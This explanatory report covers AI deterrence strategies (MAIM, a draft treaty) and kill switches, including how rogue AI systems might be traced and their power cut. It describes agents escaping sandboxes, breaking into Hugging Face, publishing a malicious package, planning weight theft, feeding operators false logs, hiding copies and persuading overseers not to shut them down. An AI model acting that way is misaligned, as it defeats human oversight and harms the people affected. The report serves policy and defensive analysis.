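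Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening whoever takes it with a loss. The threat changes behavior only if the other side knows about it, believes it, and expects the loss to outweigh the gain.

The idea has two versions for AI. In one, rival states watch each other's projects and threaten to sabotage them, with or without a treaty. In the other, a treaty bans everyone from building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) and lets its members use force against violators.

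### Why a state would sabotage its rival

The first version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

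The argument begins with what Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call an intelligence recursion, the point at which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. The first state to reach that point might pull far ahead of its rivals within months or years. It could then develop weapons that nobody else could match, perhaps including some that made other countries' nuclear forces useless. Promising to use the technology peacefully wouldn't reassure its rivals, since Russia, for example, would have little reason to trust such a promise from the United States.

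Rivals would also have reason to fear the project's failure. People would oversee very little of the work during a recursion, so they could easily lose control of the resulting system, and a rogue system would endanger every country, including the builder's allies. A rival therefore has a motive for sabotage whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong.

Hendrycks and Khoja think states also have the means to carry out the threat. Frontier data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that builders can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A builder could fix these weaknesses, but only by diverting time and money from research.

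If this argument is right, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone advises it, so MAIM is partly a prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not advocate attacks, and their policy advice is about making the threats orderly enough that nobody starts a war by mistake. The Center for AI Safety is campaigning for policymakers to adopt the strategy.

### How a threat of sabotage is supposed to work

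Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a project before it is finished, whereas under mutual assured destruction it threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. They argue that stopping a project early makes some of the usual requirements of nuclear deterrence unnecessary. The saboteur doesn't need weapons that could survive a first strike, and the victim doesn't need to know who was responsible. A project that will probably fail is a bad investment whoever sabotages it.

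David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), describes this threat as deterrence by denial, which means threatening to make a state's project fail. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens further harm, so that the state would be worse off even if its project succeeded.

Deterrence by denial works only if rivals are likely enough to stop a project that it isn't worth its cost. In an invented example, a project costs $500 billion and has a 50 percent chance of producing something its government values at $4 trillion, so the expected gain is $2 trillion. If the chance that rivals would stop the project exceeds 75 percent, the expected gain falls below $500 billion and no longer covers the cost. If the government values success at $40 trillion, that chance has to exceed 97.5 percent, and critics doubt that sabotage could be that reliable.

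Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a government that refused to stop. If rivals tied their threats to recursion in particular, the government might choose a slower, less dangerous way to develop its AI. It would also have to spend heavily to protect the project.

Rivals would not begin by bombing a data center. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps:

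1. Intelligence agencies spy on the rival's projects to learn what it is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly sabotage the work, for example by tampering with training data so that the finished model performs badly.
3. The state attacks openly through computer networks, aiming at a data center's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. It strikes the data centers physically, which Hendrycks and colleagues think will probably be unnecessary.
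5. It threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI, and the dispute becomes a wider conflict.

The fifth step moves from denial to punishment. The earlier steps give the target several chances to back down, show that the saboteur is serious, and can clarify where the limits are. Hendrycks and Khoja propose full automation of AI research as a red line, but they don't think every limit has to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They didn't define "sufficiently", and so far no rival has tested them.

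### Keeping the standoff stable

A state might attack too early because it misread a rival's project, or panic because it noticed the project too late. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to discuss the escalation ladder with each other in advance, so that no one mistakes a minor act of sabotage for the start of a war. They also want data centers built far from cities, because a strike on a remote site would kill fewer people. That should make the threat easier to believe and less terrible to carry out.

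Governments could also learn more about each other's AI work by verifying where chips are and inspecting data centers with the help of AI systems that check for forbidden work without revealing trade secrets. They could eventually share control of off-switches. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a reluctant government to accept these measures, since otherwise its rivals would have to guess from espionage what it was doing. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff will hold for some years while states build a system of verification and enforceable agreements to replace it.

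A rival's breakout time is how long it would take to advance secretly from permitted work to a dangerous capability. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that other states must be able to detect the attempt and respond in less time than that. Monitoring helps states detect an attempt sooner. The paper cites the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries let each other fly reconnaissance aircraft over their territory. Dismantling data centers and chip factories, much as navies scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, would lengthen the breakout time.

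MAIM also requires a laboratory to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing its models, yet open enough for a foreign intelligence service to watch it and, if necessary, disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept part of this, and advise states against hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a serious escalation. A government that followed their advice would deliberately leave some of its most valuable infrastructure exposed.

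### From an airstrike proposal to a draft treaty

The treaty version goes back to Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *TIME* in March 2023. It called for countries to shut down the largest computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone may use to train AI, and track every GPU sold, with "no exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries". It also argued that members should be willing to use airstrikes to destroy a forbidden cluster in a country outside the agreement, and that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

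Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky answered that the strikes would be conventional, and that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first should stand. The members would have to accept the risk that the country under attack might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky wanted them to announce their intentions well in advance, so that no government would build a cluster thinking they were bluffing. Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, was a partial precedent, though Yudkowsky conceded that threatening a country that had never signed would be extraordinary.

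Two years later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. All of them work at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The United States and China would lead the coalition and do most of the enforcing. The first article would bar every member from developing superintelligence, so both countries would give up the technology they denied to others.

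MAIM is meant to stop one state from dominating the rest, and a state that sabotages its rivals may still develop its own AI as far as they will tolerate. Barnett and Scher warn that even if the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek dominance over each other, both might rush toward superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. A ban covers that case because it applies whatever a state's motives are.

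The draft replaces MAIM's red line with numerical limits. It prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. By the usual rule of thumb, Meta used about 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, or 36 times the limit. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full rated speed would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a cheat would need a larger cluster, which inspectors could look for.

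### How the draft treaty would enforce the ban

A member that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the coalition's Executive Council could order an inspection, and the government would have to open the site within 24 hours. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles leaving it. If the Council found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

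Protective Actions include sabotage through computer networks, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A member could take them against any country, whether or not that country had joined the treaty, on credible evidence that someone there was trying to build superintelligence or was about to. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the member would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. The draft rules out annexation and regime change.

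Other members would promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression. This promise is meant to address the risk of escalation, but it would not bind a country that never joined. Scher and colleagues base the right to strike on self-defense under the UN Charter, but international lawyers would dispute that self-defense covers a strike made before an attack.

The Council would review each action afterwards, but it would decide by consensus and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block a ruling against itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires. They also say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

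They considered leaving the threat of force unstated, as many treaties do, but decided to state it. Some leaders may believe that superintelligence would benefit them, and the draft is meant to leave those leaders in no doubt about the response. Stating the threat also allows the treaty to limit it.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote an assessment of AI risk for the US government, disagree that the threat should be stated openly. Jeremie Harris was asked about preparing bombs for rogue data centers in a 2026 interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, and responded that "certain things don't have to be said". He also considers a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers instead expect a deadly AI accident to lead the American and Chinese presidents to make a deal directly, and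 they want the tools for verifying and enforcing it to be ready by then.

### States, companies and the rogue system itself

Both versions mainly concern threats against governments. A government has data centers, power plants and an economy to lose, and officials whose job is to predict what its rivals will do.

Companies are different because they operate under some government's law. The MIRI draft would have each member set penalties severe enough to deter its own researchers and firms. It would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, which should make secret work riskier for anyone who organizes it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so tracking many of them may be feasible. If a company works from a country that won't restrain it, other states would have to threaten that country's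 government.

Terrorist groups may have no territory to threaten, and some of their members expect to die. Barnett and Scher conclude that deterrence does not apply to such people. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, which they call nonproliferation.

Threatening a rogue system directly would work only if the system understood the threat and cared about losing its hardware or failing at whatever it was trying to do. It would also have to believe that people could reach its copies, which is doubtful if it has spread to machines that nobody can find. Neither MAIM nor the draft treaty depends on deterring the system itself. Hendrycks and colleagues would deny hardware to escaped AI agents, much as they would to terrorists.

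Deterrence therefore works mostly on the people who might create a rogue system, and it leaves gaps. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a company's security test, which fell far short of the automated research that MAIM is supposed to deter. The treaty's limit of 16 chips would make secret training very slow, but an escaped model the size of Llama 3.1 could run on eight. For much the same reason, Scher and colleagues want the ban in place before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, governments would have to control running models as well as training them, which would take far more intrusive measures.

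## The view that none of these measures can be relied on

Skeptics expect the prepared shutdown, the last-resort pulse and the threat of sabotage all to fail when people most need them. Some think a dangerous system would be out of reach before anyone tried to stop it. Others think a kill switch would itself be dangerous. Still others think money and political effort would do more good preventing the emergency. One person can hold all three opinions, but they lead to different policies. Yudkowsky, who expects any attempt to pull the plug to come too late, wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, by force if necessary. Many critics of kill switches want governments to have less power over AI companies.

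### Why a shutdown may come too late

Vermeer drew three conclusions from his study of worldwide countermeasures. First, existing tools are unlikely to defeat a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. He found AI programs built to hunt it down somewhat more promising than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but the idea is highly speculative, and a program independent enough to win might not stay under human control. Second, fast action by one country alone would be risky and probably insufficient, so governments should plan together before a crisis. Third, if no countermeasure works once such a crisis has begun, people must prevent it.

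The call for joint planning is closer to the case for preparation than to skepticism. Vermeer also studied only measures that the United States could take quickly, alone and with worldwide reach. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centers, though he thinks they are probably critical to any overall strategy. His pessimism therefore applies to the worst case and leaves open what would work against a system still in one building.

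It therefore matters how a system gets from one building to the worst case. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a meeting with British Foreign Office officials, describes six properties that make a system hard to shut down, and a high enough degree of any one of them could be sufficient.

| Property | How it prevents a shutdown | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The damage is done before anyone can react | Anticipating the danger; faster shutdown helps only a little |
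| Concealment | People notice the system's power or aims too late | Tools for understanding what a model is doing |
| Redundancy | The system has no single point of failure | Unclear |
| Dependence | People who rely on the system resist losing it | Avoiding dependence; planning for the loss |
| Defense | The system can use weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection | Better security; fewer weapons to seize |
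| Expansion | The system copies itself faster than people can remove it | Better cybersecurity, before it escapes |

Companies already build redundancy into ordinary online services so that they keep running if someone cuts the power to some of the machines. An organization can also come to depend on a system without any scheming by the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an organization can have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off and still find it very hard to do so, because it has nothing to replace the system with.

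The company that runs the system has its own reasons to hesitate before shutting it down. Vermeer told USA Today that shutting down a data center stops everything else running there, which exposes the company to lawsuits and angry customers. If the company isn't liable for the damage when it fails to act, shutting the system down may never be in its interest. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly complains that companies found reasons to dismiss each case of a model planning to steal its own weights in tests, for example that the model was too incompetent to succeed.

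Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on concealment, expecting an AI smarter than people to hide its plans until it has code running somewhere its operators can't reach. Some evidence suggests that today's systems could take the early steps. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside those companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment would fall far short of worldwide spread, but nobody will switch off a deployment they don't know about. Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking down a system that has spread could be effectively impossible.

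Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicts in Business Today's *A kill switch won't save us from rogue AI* that a superintelligent AI would persuade the people in charge of the switch not to use it. One answer is a dead man's switch like Petrie's chip licenses, but renewed much more often. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that data-center chips should need a new approval every minute. The AI would then have to persuade people to keep sending approvals, which is harder than talking them out of acting once.

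### The program that can change models

Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues in the USA Today report that shutting off a company's model may not stop an AI agent that uses it. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools and turns its answers into actions. If a company shuts off its model, the harness can call a competitor's, and if every American company refuses, it can call a Chinese one. A harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code, so it can run almost anywhere. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop it.

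But a harness can do nothing without a model. The companies that run the strongest models can refuse its requests, and a replacement might be weaker or decline the task. Nguyen's argument is strongest when the harness can reach a capable model that no company controls, such as a copy of downloadable weights on a stolen server. Otherwise, the argument is mainly a reason for companies to warn each other, since an off switch at one company won't be enough.

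Switching everything off would still not undo what the system had already done. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to, which may continue through people and programs that have acted on the component's output. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published would have stayed on PyPI even if someone had stopped the model a minute after publication.

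### Most incidents should be smaller

Vermeer himself gives the best reply, which is that few incidents will look like the one he studied. He told Hall that a worldwide shutdown would be almost impossible, but that a local one is "technically trivial" and could be enough for the incidents seen so far. OpenAI eventually stopped its agents with measures on its own machines.

Small incidents also matter because operators who stop a system while it is in one data center never have to stop it after it has spread worldwide. This answers the argument from expansion and much of the argument from redundancy. It is a weaker answer to the argument from speed, although Sienicki and Sienicki note that automatic limits can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem. If a system hides successfully, a local switch is useless until someone finds a reason to use it.

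Companies' reluctance is easier to fix than concealment. A legislature could remove the imbalance that worries Vermeer by making companies liable for damage that a timely shutdown would have prevented.

### The switch as a hazard

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act, the July 2026 bill that would let the government order a shutdown, argue that a mandatory switch could do more harm than the emergencies it is meant for. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), by a group of lawyers and technologists, opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. The article treats this scenario as science fiction and a poor basis for policy, and argues that a switch wouldn't solve the problem and would create new dangers for infrastructure that the economy depends on.

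Nvidia objects that attackers would exploit kill switches in chips, and CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* makes the same objection to kill switches for AI services. The Clipper Chip's flaw threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas an attacker who took control of a kill switch could shut down the service. As banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on AI agents, an attacker would gain more by shutting the agents down. The article adds that foreign governments may not want to buy AI that Washington can order turned off.

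The danger a law would add depends on how the shutdown order reaches the machines. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already stop offering it, and an intruder with enough access could presumably do the same. A rule that lets an official call the company and demand a shutdown therefore gives a hacker little new to attack, but a remote channel from a government office to every large data center would be a much better target.

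People could also use the switch by mistake. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns of disruption and economic harm if someone triggers it too readily or without clear standards. Derek Bambauer, a colleague of Nguyen's, tells USA Today that AI can also defend against cyberattacks, and that a shutdown could remove that protection. A rogue system might even benefit from its removal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats checking emergency mechanisms against human error and exploitation by AI systems as a significant unsolved challenge.

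### When the government pulled the switch

The fear that a government might use a switch against a company it dislikes now has a precedent. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30.

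*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two conflicting accounts of why it happened. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, says that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the method was narrow and revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

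Rozenshtein writes that from Anthropic's side the order looks like an overreaction at best and part of a "vindictive campaign" at worst. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Earlier in the year it had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis writes that the label followed Anthropic's refusal to let its software be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Rostoum also argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer networks. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review the research behind the order, found that the disputed technique amounted to asking the model to fix faulty code, which defenders do every day.

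Whichever account is right, the episode complicates the arguments of both sides in the debate over a kill switch law. The government shut down a leading model over contested evidence, but it did so without such a law, so defeating the bill would leave that power in place. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for shutdown orders. Rasser proposes a trusted procedure for evaluating models, with remedies proportionate to the problem. Either would restrain a hostile official better than the present arrangement does if the standards were specific, but a vague law could make abuse easier.

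### Thierer's false baseline

Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that regulation tends to set a standard that companies meet but don't exceed. A mandatory switch could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies satisfying the government's requirements instead of competing to be safer. American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, so the rule might handicap American developers without stopping a rogue system from abroad. Thierer also worries about free speech, as did opponents of a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly for that reason.

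The argument assumes that companies would do more if left alone. In 2026, despite the competition to be safe, OpenAI's staff dismissed an alarm and Anthropic failed for months to notice its own open internet connection. Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, told ITPro that a required switch wouldn't make AI secure by itself but would set an emergency baseline for developers to meet. A baseline helps most with the companies that are now below it. Thierer's worry is more convincing if officials or customers start to treat a working switch as proof that a model is safe.

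### Spending the effort on prevention

Skeptics who favor prevention disagree about how much of AI development should change. The Washington Examiner article argues for rigorous testing, security built in from the start, and infrastructure that can withstand failures. CyberScoop's article calls for stronger security rules, clear liability, and mandatory red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Bambauer would use AI to find and repair the faulty code already all over the internet, which would leave a rogue system fewer ways in. Sienicki and Sienicki would also limit how independently AI systems act and what they can reach.

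Others want to slow the whole field down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this so that safety research could catch up. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that the heads of several rival AI companies agreed, while Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of American adults said AI development should pause.

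But prevention sometimes fails. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox built to contain them, according to an article from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, who co-introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic also happened during security tests. Skeptics recommend testing more often than any other preventive measure, and anyone who tests a dangerous model needs a way to stop it.

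Prevention deserves priority when shutdown is unlikely to work, as a simple calculation shows. Let *p* be the chance that a system escapes control in a given year, and *s* the chance that a shutdown then stops it in time. The chance of an escape that nobody stops is *p* × (1 − *s*). Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10 percent. If shutdown works 60 percent of the time, the chance of an unstopped escape is 4 percent, and halving *p* or raising *s* to 80 percent would each cut that to 2 percent. If the system spreads so well that shutdown works only 5 percent of the time, the chance is 9.5 percent. Doubling *s* would then lower it only to 9 percent, while halving *p* would lower it to 4.75 percent.

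The same formula gives the point at which Thierer's false baseline would cancel a switch's benefit. If having a switch makes companies careless, *p* rises. Starting from a *p* of 10 percent, a switch that works 60 percent of the time still reduces the danger unless carelessness pushes *p* above 25 percent. For a switch that works 5 percent of the time, a rise to about 10.5 percent would cancel the benefit.

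## Can the machines be found and their power cut?

How often a shutdown works depends first on whether people can find the right machines and cut their power. Vermeer calls a local shutdown technically trivial. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) are much less confident. Their white paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concludes that if the United States decided tomorrow to cut an AI system's power, no federal or state official could do it both quickly and lawfully. The two views are largely compatible, because opening a breaker is easy for someone in the right building who has permission, and the Brown paper is about what happens when the people in the building can't or won't do it.

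### Six steps, with the grid last

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a series of escalating steps, ending with cutting power. In the table below, a deployer is a company that puts a model to use, whether or not it developed the model. A colocation operator rents out space, power and network links in a shared data center.

| Step | Who takes it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
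| Detect the problem | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect voluntarily and revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the building | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised |
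| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | One missed path is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Cutting grid power comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise step, and it affects every other customer in the building. It is less effective than having staff inside shut off the power, because they can switch off the generators and batteries along with the grid feed, while a utility can stop only its own supply. Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut a weak backstop at best. They think the realistic route, if the companies won't act, is to go through the courts, which takes time.

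Officials would cut the grid supply only if everything else had failed. A developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or have no control over the system. The system might have turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people in charge might not agree in time that they had lost control. If each of these four problems had an independent 10 percent chance of occurring, all four would occur together in one emergency out of 10,000. But Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause all of them by deceiving or coercing the people involved, so treating them as independent could badly understate the risk.

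### An agent on leased servers

The paper's main example is a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify. Colgan and colleagues are more interested in an emergency that requires a response but isn't severe enough for officials to ignore legal obstacles, as they might if civilization were at stake.

In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it as an agent on rented capacity in a colocation data center. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's genuine customer account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. It also gives the firm false logs, and the firm's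 monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The developer can't help much here because its license limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the servers. The data center's operator could still switch off the right servers if someone identified them and persuaded or compelled the operator to act.

The paper gives five reasons an order to cut power could fail today, including trouble locating the agent, backup power on site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) treats the legal problem as the main one, since grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. It adds that a court-ordered disconnection could take long enough for the agent to copy itself.

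Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly set themselves up elsewhere. They concede that some agents apparently can, and that shutting down the hardware is unlikely to work against one that moves faster than people can detect it and issue an order. The largest Llama 3.1 model, at 405 gigabytes, would take about five and a half minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second, or 54 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. An agent would also need access to its own weights and suitable chips at the destination, and getting those might take far longer. An order that arrives after two days would still leave it plenty of time to try.

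### Tracing a system to its hardware

Investigators would usually begin with a victim's logs, which record the network address each connection came from. Public registers show which company holds that address. If the company is a cloud provider, its records should show which customer was using the address at the time, who pays the bill, and which physical machine ran the customer's programs.

An intruder can make tracing much slower by sending its traffic through computers it has already broken into. The first address then leads only to another victim, and investigators have to start again with that victim's logs. Each computer in the chain may belong to a different company, perhaps in a different country, and some companies will want a legal order before they hand over customer records. The harness may also be on a different machine from the model it calls, so shutting down the harness's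 machine could leave the model running.

If the chain has four links and each takes 12 hours of phone calls and paperwork, tracing the agent takes two days. If the agent changes machines every day, investigators will keep finding machines it has already left.

Billing records are probably the best evidence when someone has rented the hardware, because a provider wants to know who is paying. They help less in the leased-server example. The account is genuine and the firm pays its bills, so the account doesn't look suspicious until someone traces the attacks to it. If the agent runs on stolen computing time, the billing records identify the victim of the theft.

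Electricity use can reveal a large training cluster but is a poor way to find one running copy. A server with eight H100 chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), a presentation by a grid reliability engineer, reports that when a group of Virginia data centers left the grid in 2024, the individual connections that lost load ranged from 2 to 85 megawatts. Even the smallest could supply about 200 such servers. A colocation operator may measure each customer's power separately, which narrows the search, but the operator can't use those readings to distinguish a rogue model from an ordinary one doing similar work.

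There is little direct evidence on how long tracing takes. According to Cohesity's *When AI agents go rogue*, Hugging Face disclosed on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous agent system had broken into its servers, and OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own. The time between these public statements is only a rough guide, because OpenAI had begun stopping the agents on July 19. The agents should also have been fairly easy to trace, since they belonged to a well-known American company that was willing to acknowledge them.

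Companies could speed up the search by keeping better records. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises companies to list their agents and give each one its own identity, so that staff can limit or revoke its access. The same records would help investigators identify which agent had taken an action and where it ran. They wouldn't cover an agent that had created unlisted accounts for itself.

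The essay *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a tabletop exercise in Washington in which the players responded to an obvious warning by unplugging all the servers, internationally. This took them a few months, and by then a highly capable AI was hiding on a handful of computers. The players judged that they had lost. A game can't show how likely this outcome is, because its designers and players decide what the AI can do.

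### What keeps the servers running

Once investigators have an address, they have to deal with the backup power that keeps the servers on. Most large data centers normally run on grid power. When the voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over at once, usually running on batteries. According to the *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, some sites use UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts each, while others put units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the server racks. The batteries only need to last through a brief disturbance or until a generator starts. Some sites instead use a spinning flywheel, which supplies power while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

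With the generators running, how long a site lasts depends on its fuel and its load:

*t = F / (r × P)*

Here *t* is the time in hours, *F* the fuel in liters, *r* the liters burned per megawatt-hour, and *P* the load in megawatts. A large diesel generator burns very roughly 270 liters per megawatt-hour. A site with 260,000 liters of fuel and a load of 20 megawatts would therefore burn 5,400 liters an hour and run for about 48 hours.

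If the operator switched off three-quarters of the 20-megawatt load, the same fuel would last about eight days. At half a megawatt, enough for a few dozen eight-chip servers and their cooling, it would last about 80 days. Real generators are less efficient at such light loads, so the actual time would be shorter than 80 days, but cutting the load would still make the fuel last longer. An operator determined to protect one customer, or a system that had taken over the building's controls, could therefore keep selected servers running long after the rest of the building had gone dark. Fuel deliveries would extend the time further unless officials stopped the trucks.

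Backup power can also fail. The Star's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (2026) reports that rapid swings in AI's power demand are causing batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction or wear out early. If the generators don't start, the servers stop when the batteries run down. Such failures would make a grid cut more effective at some sites, but officials couldn't know in advance which ones.

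A growing number of sites also generate electricity for everyday use. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* describes developers turning to off-grid power, or to temporary generators while they wait for a full grid connection. Anthropic is putting $3.4 billion into on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. The article also cites the insurance broker Howden's estimate that data centers would have to get up to 58 percent of their power from alternative sources if the industry kept growing at its present rate without drawing more power from the grid.

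Cutting the grid connection may have no effect on such a site, and the power company may be the wrong organization to call. Turbines fed by a pipeline have no tank to run dry, so someone would also have to stop the gas or get the operator to turn the turbines off.

### When data centers left the grid

Three events in Virginia show how well the changeover to backup power works. Around 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a protective device failed on a 230-kilovolt power line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. Data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor typically produces, switched to backup power.

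The data centers' own controls, not the utility, took them off the grid, according to NERC. Some of those controls count disturbances, and typically disconnect a data center after three within a minute and keep it off the grid until a person reconnects it. About 1,260 megawatts dropped off at the third dip and didn't return for hours. According to Bauer, the lost load was spread over about 60 connections at 25 to 30 substations, so anyone trying to disconnect the same data centers deliberately would have had to open many switches.

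A similar event followed on February 17, 2025. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, puts it at about 1,500 megawatts. NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 megawatts, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

The largest event came on July 22, 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the preliminary findings. At 7:56 a.m. part of a 230-kilovolt line pulled free from its fitting, and 2,970 megawatts of data centers switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to leave the grid. The net transfer was about 3,800 megawatts. Customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

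Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in Virginia as evidence that backup power keeps data centers running after they lose the grid. The events support this for the switch to backup power, which thousands of megawatts of equipment made without warning. They are weaker evidence that data centers can run on backup power for long, because the sites returned to the grid within minutes or hours, and grid power was available again almost immediately. Grid operators also measured how much load left the grid, which doesn't prove that every server stayed on.

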